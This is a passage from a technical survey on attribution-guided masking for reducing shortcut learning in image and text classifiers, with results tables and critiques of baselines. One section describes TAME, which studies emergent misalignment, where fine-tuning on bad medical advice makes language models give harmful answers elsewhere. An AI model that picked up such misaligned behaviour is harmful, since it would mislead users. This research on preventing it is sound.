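Xiao and colleagues start from a diagram of how a photograph comes about. The object's class $S$ determines how the object looks, $H_s$. The domain $D$, such as the setting or style, determines how the rest of the image looks, $H_d$. Together $H_s$ and $H_d$ produce the image. A hidden confounder $C$, such as the time or place of the photograph, influences both the class and the domain, which creates the path

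$$H_d \leftarrow D \leftarrow C \rightarrow S \rightarrow H_s$$

This path makes the background correlate with the object, although neither causes the other. In their example, every red admiral butterfly in a dataset sits on flowers, so the flowers are a shortcut.

They assume that the pretrained model relies on the butterfly and that fine-tuning teaches it to rely on the flowers too. Two kinds of altered image should then make the pretrained and fine-tuned models disagree:

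- If another background replaces the flowers, it may mislead the fine-tuned model but not the pretrained one.
- If something else replaces the butterfly, the fine-tuned model may still predict "red admiral" from the flowers, while the pretrained model has no reason to.

The diagram does not show that CLIP separates the object from its background. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* cautions that a zero-shot model can rely on spurious correlations found in both its pretraining data and the test data. If red admirals usually sat on flowers in CLIP's training images too, CLIP may have learned the same shortcut, and a method that keeps the fine-tuned model close to CLIP would preserve it.

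### Masks, fills and distillation

During fine-tuning, the method uses the current network to compute a class activation map, which scores each patch by its contribution to the label. Xiao and colleagues compared three ways to choose which patches to hide. An object mask hides patches that score above a threshold, a context mask hides those that score below it, and a random mask hides patches at random.

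Xiao et al. also compared three ways of handling the hidden patches. The first drops them, which is possible because a transformer can process an incomplete set of patches. The second replaces them with the patches at the same positions in one other training image. The third takes each replacement patch from a different image.

An object mask may hide the whole butterfly, so training on the result with the label "red admiral" would teach the network to recognise butterflies by flowers. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the labels only for unaltered images. For masked images, the target is the output of the pretrained model, a technique known as distillation. With $\hat f$ for the pretrained image encoder, $f$ for the encoder during fine-tuning, $g$ for the classification layer and $x_{cf}$ for the masked image, the loss is

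$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}\big(\hat f(x_{cf}),\,f(x_{cf})\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the squared difference between the two encoders' features, and its weight $\beta$ is 30 in all the experiments. When the butterfly is gone but the flowers remain, the second term pushes the network's features for the image toward CLIP's, whatever the original label was.

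Xiao et al. tested whether their object masks fall on objects by comparing the masks with outlines from a segmentation model on images of dogs, cats and birds. At a threshold of 0.3, the lowest in their main comparison, the mask covered 39% of the image and 65% of the object. At 0.6, it covered 10% of the image and 23% of the object. The masks favour the object but leave much of it visible, so CLIP may still recognise it. This is one of their reasons for pasting in patches from other images, which disturb what remains.

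### Which masks and fills worked best

The table gives accuracy for ViT-B/32, averaged over three runs. The last column averages the three shifted test sets shown and two others, ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet) and ObjectNet (objects shown from new viewpoints on new backgrounds).

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Shifted average |
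|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 63.4% | 69.3% | 42.3% | 31.4% | 48.7% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 75.9% | 57.0% | 39.8% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Distillation on unmasked images | 76.9% | 69.2% | 45.6% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| Random mask, patches dropped | 77.5% | 66.4% | 45.7% | 30.8% | 51.2% |
| Context mask, patches dropped | 77.8% | 66.7% | 45.6% | 30.0% | 51.1% |
| Object mask, patches dropped | 77.7% | 67.6% | 46.2% | 31.5% | 51.9% |
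| Random mask, one other image | 77.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% | 33.4% | 52.7% |
| Context mask, one other image | 77.2% | 68.8% | 46.5% | 32.9% | 52.6% |
| Object mask, one other image | 77.5% | 69.7% | 46.9% | 33.8% | 53.1% |
| Random mask, several images | 78.0% | 67.4% | 46.1% | 31.9% | 51.9% |
| Context mask, several images | 78.2% | 66.5% | 45.5% | 30.0% | 51.1% |
| Object mask, several images | 77.9% | 68.1% | 46.6% | 33.0% | 52.6% |

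Object masks filled from one other image gave the best average on the shifted sets, 8.9 points above standard fine-tuning. Most of that gain, 7.1 points, came from distillation on unmasked images. Random masks with the same fill added 1.4 points, and using the map to place the masks added the remaining 0.4.

With the other two fills, object masks scored 0.7 points higher than random ones. The fill made a larger difference, as replacing the hidden patches with patches from one other image, instead of dropping them, added 1.2 points for object masks and 1.5 for random and context masks.

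Context masks and object masks hide opposite parts of the image, yet with the best fill their results differ by only half a point. ObjectNet is the test set most relevant to the flowers because it changes the backgrounds. Accuracy on ObjectNet was 39.5% after standard fine-tuning, 45.3% with distillation alone, 47.8% with random masks and 48.0% with object masks.

The random masks used as a control may differ from the object masks in size as well as shape. The random masks hid 25%, 50% or 75% of the patches, while the object masks hid whatever scored above the threshold, and Xiao and colleagues chose each setting by validation accuracy. Matching the sizes more closely could make the 0.4-point difference larger or smaller.

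*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) gets close to the same result without masks, by averaging the weights of the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned one. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, this scored 52.4% on the shifted sets, against 53.1% for object masks. With ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that uses smaller patches, averaging scored 63.0% and masking 63.3%. Averaging was better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and masking was better on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

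### How SS-CA chooses what to hide

SS-CA builds on LIMA, an attribution method that Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, designed to take account of how parts of an image work together. LIMA divides the image into regions and ranks them by building up a set one region at a time. If $F(A)$ measures how well a set of regions $A$ explains the prediction, the value of adding region $v$ is

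$$\Delta(v \mid A) = F(A \cup \{v\}) - F(A)$$

This value depends on the regions already in the set. One wing may be strong evidence for a bird, but once it is included, the second adds little. Other regions may be useful only in combination, and some may lower the score. A Grad-CAM map gives each location a single score, so it can't represent these relations. Chen and colleagues also object that the quality of such maps depends heavily on the choice of network layer.

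The insertion and deletion tests measure how well an attribution method ranks image regions by importance. The insertion test reveals the regions from most to least important, and a good ranking restores the model's confidence quickly. The deletion test removes them in the same order, and a good ranking makes confidence drop quickly. LIMA improved on earlier methods by an average of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion.

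SS-CA changes the goal of the search. Instead of looking for the regions that best explain the correct class, it looks for regions whose removal moves the prediction towards a rival class:

1. Divide the image into regions and start with an empty set.
2. For each region not yet in the set, remove it together with those already chosen, and record the network's scores for the correct class and the rival. These are the deletion scores.
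3. Show the network only the chosen regions and the candidate, and record the score for the correct class. This is the insertion score.
4. Add the candidate with the best combined score. A region does well if removing it helps the rival and hurts the correct class, and if it supports the correct class when shown.
5. Repeat until the search reaches a limit on the number of steps.

This search is greedy, because it takes the best region at each step and never revisits earlier choices. The best settings weighted the deletion part four times as heavily as the insertion part and stopped the search after at most 20 steps.

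Even a greedy search needs many evaluations. With 50 regions, it tests 50 candidates in the first step, 49 in the second, and so on, for a total of 810 over 20 steps. If each test needs one forward pass for deletion and one for insertion, a single image takes 1,620 passes, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one partial backward pass. SS-CA therefore runs the search only at intervals during training, and on a limited number of images per batch. Its developers report that it takes less time and memory than training with standard LIMA, but this is largely because it searches less often.

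### Two filters and a mixed fill

The 2026 version discards many of the masked images. Let $z_y$ be the network's raw score (logit) for the correct class and $z_r$ the one for the rival. A masked image $\tilde x$ passes only if the margin between them has fallen and the predicted class is still the same:

$$z_y(\tilde x) - z_r(\tilde x) < z_y(x) - z_r(x), \qquad \arg\max_k z_k(\tilde x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x)$$

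Suppose a photograph of a robin scores 8 for "robin" and 5 for the rival class. The masked image passes if its scores are 6.5 and 6, but fails if they are 5.5 and 6, because the prediction has switched. With only these two classes, the loss rises from 0.05 on the original to 0.47 on the masked image that passes, so the masked image has much more influence on the next update.

The second filter guards against masks that hide the core feature. If the network still classifies the image as a robin, some evidence for that class must remain, though it may be another shortcut.

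The 2025 version did nearly the opposite. It kept an image only if the network's confidence in the rival class exceeded a threshold, and its developers presented a switched prediction as a sign of success. The network then had to learn the label "robin" from images it no longer classified as robins.

The developers also reversed their view of the fill. In 2025 they filled the hidden regions with background patches from other images, arguing that black areas or noise could become new shortcuts. In 2026 they argue that external backgrounds can distort the meaning of an image too, and they fill each region with a mixture of milder versions of the image:

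$$\tilde x = M * x + (1-M) * \big(\omega_1 x_{\text{low}} + \omega_2 x_{\text{blur}} + \omega_3 x_{\text{mean}}\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{low}}$ keeps only the low frequencies (broad areas of colour and shading without fine detail), $x_{\text{blur}}$ is a blurred copy, and $x_{\text{mean}}$ is a mean fill. The best weights were 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

This seems to contradict the finding of Xiao and colleagues that patches from another image worked best, but only one of the two methods trains on masked images with their original labels. Training on an image with a label it no longer fits teaches the network something false, whereas the same image does no harm and may even be useful if the label isn't used.

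The milder fill also hides less, because three quarters of the mixture is low-frequency or blurred content, which preserves colour and coarse shape. If the shortcut is green grass, the region stays green and loses only its texture. SS-CA therefore weakens shortcuts based on fine detail more than those based on colour.

The network trains on the original images and the masked ones together, with a loss of the form

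$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda_{\text{aug}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}$$

The 2025 version weighted the two parts equally, while the best $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$ in the 2026 version was 0.03. As in RelDrop, a shortcut still predicts the label in the unaltered images, and with a weight of 3% on the masked images, most of the incentive to use it remains.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

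The 2025 experiments used three networks: CLIP ViT-B/32, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ResNet-101. They trained only a linear classification layer on top of the frozen CLIP encoder (a linear probe), but trained the other two networks in full. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. "Distillation" is the method of Xiao and colleagues, as re-run by SS-CA's developers.

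| Network and training set | ImageNet-R: standard | Distillation | SS-CA | ImageNet-Sketch: standard | Distillation | SS-CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet-100 | 60.94% | 60.99% | 62.59% | 57.56% | 58.10% | 59.07% |
| ViT, ImageNet-100 | 53.15% | 53.55% | 54.94% | 47.81% | 48.12% | 49.71% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-100 | 50.13% | 50.54% | 51.22% | 45.76% | 45.94% | 46.45% |
| CLIP, TinyImageNet | 46.43% | 45.86% | 46.87% | 54.99% | 54.78% | 55.77% |
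| ViT, TinyImageNet | 24.40% | 24.43% | 25.99% | 30.90% | 30.92% | 31.56% |
| ResNet-101, TinyImageNet | 11.29% | 11.35% | 13.66% | 11.34% | 11.34% | 12.15% |
| CLIP, ImageNet-1k | 31.63% | 31.65% | 31.89% | 33.94% | 33.99% | 34.35% |

SS-CA had the highest accuracy in every row, beating standard training by 0.26 to 2.37 points. The gains were smallest on the full ImageNet, where in-distribution accuracy rose from 71.44% to 72.07%. With CLIP on ImageNet-100, accuracy rose by 1.64 points on ordinary test images and 1.65 on ImageNet-R, which looks like a general improvement rather than reduced reliance on shortcuts.

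The same version also helped when the developers corrupted the ImageNet-100 test images. Accuracy rose from 72.76% to 75.66% under random noise, a larger gain than on clean images, but by only 0.94 points under blur, a smaller gain.

The gains are much larger in the 2026 version. With CLIP, accuracy rose by 5.70 points on ImageNet-1k and by 18.04 on ImageNet-R. With ResNet-101 trained on TinyImageNet, it rose by 9.52 points on ImageNet-R and 11.33 on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 2.37 and 0.81 in 2025. The search had the same goal in both versions, so most of the increase probably comes from the new fill, the new filters or the tuning. TinyImageNet remains difficult for the search. In one low-resolution example, the attribution map was spread out and did not clearly mark the regions that drove the prediction.

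### Why the distillation method gained almost nothing

The re-run of the distillation method changed accuracy by less than 0.6 points in every row, and two of the CLIP results were worse than with standard training. The original experiments showed a gain of 8.9 points, but the CLIP results are not meaningfully comparable with that figure. The distillation term compares the features of the pretrained encoder with those of the encoder during fine-tuning. If the encoder is frozen, the two are the same network, so the term is zero for every image and has no effect on the classification layer. Unless the method was adapted for SS-CA, the CLIP re-run was equivalent to standard training.

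In that case, the two CLIP columns differ only by noise between runs. This noise reaches 0.57 points on the smaller training sets, more than the 0.44 points SS-CA gains on ImageNet-R after training on TinyImageNet.

The ViT and ResNet-101 were trained in full, so distillation could have had an effect there. But the method depends on a teacher that is more robust than ordinary fine-tuned networks, as CLIP is, and these networks did not start from CLIP. The re-run shows that the method doesn't transfer easily to other pretrained networks, but it doesn't contradict the original result for CLIP.

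### Grad-CAM against subset selection

The 2025 version includes an experiment that varies the attribution method, using CLIP on ImageNet-100:

| How the mask was chosen | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 89.50% | 60.94% | 57.56% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.04% | 61.21% | 57.98% |
| LIMA | 90.41% | 61.55% | 58.32% |
| Grad-CAM, aimed at the rival class | 89.14% | 60.90% | 56.89% |
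| LIMA, aimed at the rival class | 91.14% | 62.59% | 59.07% |
| The same, with additional backgrounds | 91.28% | 62.68% | 59.14% |

LIMA's masks raised accuracy by 0.34 to 0.37 points over Grad-CAM's on the three test sets, a small gain given that its maps take much more compute. Searching for regions that favour a rival class added another 0.73 to 1.04 points with LIMA, more than the change of map had, but with Grad-CAM it lowered accuracy below that of training without masks.

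Neither the table nor the main comparisons include random masks. Grad-CAM masks score 0.27 points higher than no masks on ImageNet-R, but random masks might have produced the whole gain. If random masks would have done better than Grad-CAM, part of LIMA's gain would also come from masking in general.

The additional backgrounds contributed at most 0.14 points. They came from "ImageNet and its variants", and if those variants included ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, the training data would have contained patches of test images.

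### How much comes from the fill

The 2026 version repeats this kind of experiment with CLIP on the full ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, standard training scored 31.6%. Better attribution raised this to 34.8%, and adding the mixed fill raised it to 49.7%. About 3 points of the 18-point gain came with the choice of region and 15 with the fill.

This split is approximate. The fill was added last, on top of masks from the full search, so the search may help more with the mixed fill than without it. Training with the mixed fill at random places would measure that, and would also test a simpler explanation, that softening parts of a photograph makes the classifier rely less on fine texture. Paintings and sketches lack photographic texture, so blurring random regions, or even whole images, might raise accuracy on ImageNet-R without any attribution map.

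Xiao and colleagues did include random masks in their experiment, and there too, what filled the masked region mattered more than where the mask was placed, although both effects were between 0 and 1.5 points. RelDrop's result on ImageNet-R suggests the opposite, since targeting the mask accounted for all of its average gain there.

### Whether the baseline was fully trained

An 18-point gain is surprising because SS-CA freezes CLIP's encoder and can only change how the final layer weighs its features. The masked images also have a weight of just 3% in the loss. The 5.70-point gain on ordinary ImageNet images is hard to explain as protection from shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work on those images. Both gains would be easier to understand if the baseline had stopped training well short of its best accuracy.

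The learning rate makes this plausible. All the networks trained for 30 epochs in batches of 128 images, at a learning rate that started at 0.000001 and gradually fell. Xiao and colleagues used a rate 30 times as high to fine-tune all of CLIP, and a new classification layer usually needs a higher rate than pretrained weights do. The optimiser, AdamW, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. Thirty epochs of ImageNet are about 300,000 steps, so a weight could move by about 0.15 if every update pushed it in the same direction, and by much less in practice. On ImageNet-100, the limit is about a tenth of that.

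Other researchers fitted their linear probes more thoroughly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* ran the optimiser for up to 1,000 iterations and searched a wide range of regularisation strengths. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* tried 64 combinations of settings for each type of regularisation, but notes that training sometimes ended before reaching an optimum.

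The next table shows how accuracy changed in these studies when a linear probe replaced the zero-shot classifier. The zero-shot figures for SS-CA's baseline are the ones Xiao and colleagues report for the same version of CLIP.

| Linear probe | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's largest version | +9.2 | −4.7 | −2.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | +11.5 | −6.8 | −1.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, SS-CA's baseline | +8.0 | −37.7 | −8.4 |

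A drop of 37.7 points on ImageNet-R is far outside the usual range. Part of it may come from a difference in scoring. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Xiao and colleagues let the model choose only among those 200. If SS-CA's developers let it choose among all 1,000, the same model would score lower. This difference cannot explain the result on ImageNet-Sketch, because that dataset covers all 1,000 classes. The drop there is still three to six times as large as in the other studies.

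SS-CA's 49.7% on ImageNet-R is also 19.6 points below the 69.3% that the same version of CLIP scores without training on ImageNet. If the linear probe had fallen only five to seven points below that score, as in the other two studies, it would have scored about 62% to 65% without masks. Object masks with distillation reached 69.7% on ImageNet-R and 77.5% on ImageNet. Even allowing for a difference in scoring, SS-CA seems to have recovered part of a loss that training the baseline better might have avoided.

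## Masking salient words in text classifiers

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts, and several methods hide the words they rely on or reduce those words' influence. Removing a word can change a sentence's meaning, so the original label may no longer be correct. This is less of a problem with images, because hiding part of a cow photo usually leaves the label "cow" correct.

### What a shortcut looks like in text

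The usual example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets, and a negation is an easy way to write a contradiction. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". A simple classifier performed well on such data when given only the hypotheses.

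Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that in MNLI, a large inference dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis.

Masking individual words cannot remove a shortcut based on word overlap without also removing much of what the sentences say. When a hypothesis repeats the words of its premise, a model may predict entailment without checking who did what to whom. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". HANS, a test set for this shortcut, contains only pairs with complete word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) reports that the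 language model BERT, trained on MNLI, got 99.2% of the entailing pairs in HANS right but only 12.9% of the others.

### When removing a word changes the label

Joshi and colleagues separate two kinds of spurious word by asking what would happen to the label if the word changed. Let $x_i$ be a word, $x_{-i}$ the rest of the text, $y$ the label, and $Y(X_i = x_i)$ the label the text would have with that word in place. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change the label:

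$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \ne x_i) \ne y \mid X_i = x_i,\ X_{-i} = x_{-i},\ Y = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the word into a text with another label would produce $y$:

$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \ne x_i,\ X_{-i} = x_{-i},\ Y \ne y\big)$$

A director's name in a film review has low sufficiency and low necessity, so a mask can hide "Spielberg" safely. Negation has low sufficiency but high necessity. In one of the paper's examples, the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum, and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. With "not" masked, nobody can tell what the label should be. A network that trains on the masked sentence with the label "contradiction" has to memorise the example or find another shortcut.

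They tested the distinction by removing features from the internal representation of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Removing word overlap, which is often necessary, greatly reduced accuracy on the examples where overlap misleads, but removing a planted "!!", which is irrelevant to the meaning, had little effect.

An attribution map does not distinguish shortcuts from words that really determine the sentiment. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) ranked words by the attention that BERT classifiers gave them, then asked human annotators whether each word really determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that were shortcuts. The second column gives the share after adding two filters. One keeps words that matter in one dataset but not in another, and the other keeps words whose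 synonyms change the model's accuracy.

| Reviews | Attention alone | With both filters |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 32% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 18% | 56% |
| Amazon Kitchen | 78% | 100% |

On SST-2, the top words by attention included "terrific" and "heartfelt", so masking words based on attention alone would mostly hide the core feature. On kitchen reviews, it would mostly hide brand names and utensils.

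Wang and colleagues then masked only the shortcuts that annotators had confirmed, and retrained. Across six transfers between review datasets, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on average and by 1.4 at most. In a separate task, the classifier had to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies. Masking during training narrowed its accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, because accuracy on women fell from 99.5% to 92.4% while accuracy on men fell only slightly.

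Rewriting a sentence is safer than deleting from it. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model remove a suspected shortcut with a minimal edit, a program confirm that the shortcut was gone, and a second language model check that the label was still correct. They then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten shortcuts they tested and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. They used the edits only for testing, and corrected the models by retraining the last layer on data in which each confirmed shortcut was balanced across the labels. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points.

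### AD-DROP: blocking attention instead of words

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *AD-DROP*, leave the text intact and interfere with how the network reads it. In each layer of a transformer, every token (a word or part of a word) gathers information from the others. An attention map $A_h$ records how much weight each token gives to each other token, and a layer has several such maps, one for each "head" $h$. AD-DROP has four steps:

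1. Run the model and note the class $\tilde c$ it predicts.
2. Compute how sensitive the score $F_{\tilde c}$ for that class is to each attention position:

$$B_h = \frac{\partial F_{\tilde c}(A)}{\partial A_h}$$

3. In each row of $B_h$, mark the share $p$ of positions with the highest scores, and block each marked position with probability $q$.
4. Run the model again with those positions blocked, and train on the correct label.

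For a text of 20 tokens with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$, each token loses about three of its six most important links. The method uses the predicted class for the same reason MaskTune does, and using the correct class instead lowered accuracy.

When AD-DROP blocks an attention link to a word, other tokens and heads can still attend to that word, and on five of the eight main datasets the method acts only in the first layer. A word such as "not" can therefore still affect the output. This means the label is less likely to become false, but it also leaves shortcuts available, much as muting single units does in image networks.

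The idea came from a pilot experiment with RoBERTa on MRPC, a dataset of possible paraphrases. When Yang and colleagues blocked low-scoring positions, the model fitted the training data quickly but did badly on validation data. Blocking high-scoring positions slowed the fitting and reduced overfitting, while random blocking helped only slightly. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-100, where hiding salient regions did worst.

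Blocking the best evidence in every epoch made training unstable, so AD-DROP alternates between ordinary fine-tuning in odd epochs and blocking in even ones. The next table shows scores averaged over four small datasets, including MRPC.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.53 | 81.45 |
| Random positions blocked | 78.70 | 83.05 |
| AD-DROP | 79.65 | 83.63 |
| AD-DROP in every epoch | 77.83 | 82.38 |

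Random blocking accounts for about 70% of AD-DROP's gain. The rest, 1.0 point for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa, may be noise. When Yang and colleagues repeated AD-DROP with five random seeds, it averaged 78.70 for BERT and 82.85 for RoBERTa, no better than random blocking in the table. They did not repeat random blocking. AD-DROP also took 2 to 4.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while random blocking took about 1.4 times as long.

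AD-DROP raised the average score across eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The gains on development data were 1.98 points for BERT and 1.29 for RoBERTa, but on the hidden test data they were only 0.87 and 0.62. Searching up to 81 combinations of $p$ and $q$ probably inflated the development scores.

The out-of-distribution results have no random control. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 69.83% to 70.49% on HANS, and from 47.90% to 51.25% on PAWS-X, a set of misleading paraphrase pairs. PAWS-X has two classes, so both of its scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

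### MASKER: rebuilding keywords and doubting fragments

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, do mask words, but they avoid training on masked text with its original label. They first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and use its attention to choose a fixed list of keywords, ten per class. Token $t$ has the score

$$s(t) = \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{1}{n_{t,x}} \sum_{i:\,t_i = t} \frac{a_i}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

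where $a_i$ is the attention to position $i$ in document $x$ and $n_{t,x}$ counts how often the token occurs there. The sum runs over all documents, so a word can enter the list by being common as well as by attracting attention. A simpler alternative chooses words that are frequent in one class and rare in the others, but it tended to pick uninformative ones such as "305".

A new model then trains on the original texts with two additional terms:

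$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsure}}$$

- **Rebuild the keywords.** The algorithm masks each keyword with probability 0.5, and the model must predict the missing words from their context.
- **Be unsure without context.** The algorithm masks each word that is not a keyword with probability 0.9. The loss is the divergence between the model's output and equal probabilities for all classes, so the model learns not to classify from keywords alone.

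In the review "The soup was delicious and the waiter friendly", a keyword might be "delicious". The rebuilding term trains the model to predict "delicious" from the other words. Under the other term, the model might receive only "delicious" and be trained to output 50% positive, 50% negative. That target is questionable, because "delicious" alone is good evidence of a positive review, but the term's weight in the cross-domain experiments is only 0.0001.

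Moon and colleagues also trained on keyword-masked texts with their original labels, as is common, and found that this worked worse than rebuilding the keywords. This result fits the concern about false labels.

The table shows accuracy when BERT was trained on one set of reviews and classified another. The average covers six transfers among Fine Food and two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. All rows except the first use a separate yes-or-no output for each class.

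| Training | Keywords | Average of six transfers | Fine Food to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | – | 82.8% | 67.6% |
| Separate outputs only | – | 81.3% | 64.6% |
| Rebuild | random | 84.3% | 78.8% |
| Rebuild | by attention | 85.4% | 75.6% |
| Be unsure | random | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Be unsure | by attention | 84.7% | 75.8% |
| Both terms | by attention | 87.5% | 80.0% |

MASKER scored 4.7 points higher than ordinary BERT on average and 12.4 points higher on the hardest transfer, with almost no loss on the original domains. The benefit of choosing keywords by attention rather than at random is much less clear. It raised the score by 1.1 points when the rebuilding term was used alone and lowered it by 1.0 when the other term was used alone. On the hardest transfer, random keywords with only one of the two terms came within half a point of the full method. Moon and colleagues did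 not test random keywords with both terms together, so the effect of keyword choice on the full method is unknown. They also trained MASKER for six to eight epochs and ordinary BERT for three or four, though all models trained until convergence.

Keywords chosen by attention were more useful than random ones for recognising texts on unfamiliar topics. On Amazon reviews, the area under the ROC curve for this task (guessing gives 50%) was 80.6% without masking, 80.5% when the model rebuilt random keywords and 83.3% when it rebuilt those chosen by attention. With both terms, it reached 85.5%.

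### Penalising attribution: a 2026 test with eight seeds

*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) drops predictable tokens without using attribution, while *Learning to Focus* (2025) uses gradients to find misleading tokens in a prompt and masks them before a student model learns from a teacher. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) is the best-documented recent test of attribution-guided masking in text classification. It ran every variant with eight random seeds and included a random-token control.

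Their method multiplies the gradient of the loss by each token's final hidden state, sums the result into a score $a_i$, and flags the quarter of tokens $\mathcal{M}$ with the largest scores. It then penalises those scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} a_i^2$$

Despite the name, this version leaves the text unaltered. The full version adds a term that masks the flagged words and uses a language model to fill in plausible alternatives. The classifier is trained to represent both texts alike if its prediction stays the same. This check catches replacements that change the correct label only if they also change the classifier's prediction.

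RoBERTa was trained on text from three domains and then classified text from a fourth. The table gives the absolute difference between the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) on the training domains and the score on the new one.

| New domain | Penalty only | Full method | Full method, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Amazon | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
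| Hotel reviews | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Choosing tokens by attribution made no clear difference on the three review domains. On tweets it reduced the gap by 0.017, slightly less than two standard errors, so the advantage is plausible but not certain.

A smaller gap does not always mean a better classifier. On Amazon, the full method scored higher on the new domain (0.935) than on the training domains (0.914), so a larger gap could have been an improvement. On tweets, a rival method called Fish had a slightly larger gap (0.247) than the attribution method, but scored almost the same on the tweets themselves (0.707 against 0.706). Harkare and colleagues don't report these scores for the random-token version.

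The comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, RoBERTa trained in the ordinary way on the same three domains. The figure for plain RoBERTa on tweets, 0.271, averages the results of models each trained on a single domain. The improvement from 0.271 to 0.244 therefore includes any benefit of more varied training data.

### Masking the loss instead of the text

A generative language model learns by predicting each token of its training examples, so a method can keep it from learning to predict a particular token while leaving that token in the input. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) used this against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data causes harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment differs from a classifier's shortcut, but in both, a model learns a pattern from its training data that does harm elsewhere.

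The data consisted of 6,849 medical questions with bad advice. Masud and Parvez took a model that had already trained on such advice and scored each token $y_i$ of the answers by how much the training had raised its probability, given the question $x$ and the preceding tokens:

$$s(i) = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

They then fine-tuned smaller models on the same text but set the loss to zero for the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. Those tokens stayed in the input as context, so the meaning of each sentence was unchanged. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to eight non-medical questions, with 100 answers per question.

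| Fine-tuning | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on all tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Nearly all of the effect here comes from choosing the tokens by score. In Llama, the high-scoring tokens included few medical terms and many words expressing unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

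The random mask removed as many tokens as the targeted mask, but not as much of the learning they carried. The highest-scoring 10% of tokens held half of the total positive score, so masking the top 40% removed most of what fine-tuning would have taught. Llama's perplexity on unseen bad advice (higher means worse prediction) was 12.5 with the targeted mask and 6.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, so the model may have stayed aligned partly because it learned less from the data overall. It did learn much of the medical content, since its perplexity on medical words was only 1.3 times as high as with the random mask, compared with 3.7 times on words expressing certainty. Each condition ran with a single seed, and Masud and Parvez leave to future work a random mask that removes equally surprising tokens.

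## Combining attribution-guided masking with defences against adversarial attack

Some researchers combine attribution-guided masking with training against adversarial attacks. They suspect that networks' reliance on a few fragile features causes both shortcut learning and vulnerability to attack.

### Shortcuts, triggers and adversarial perturbations

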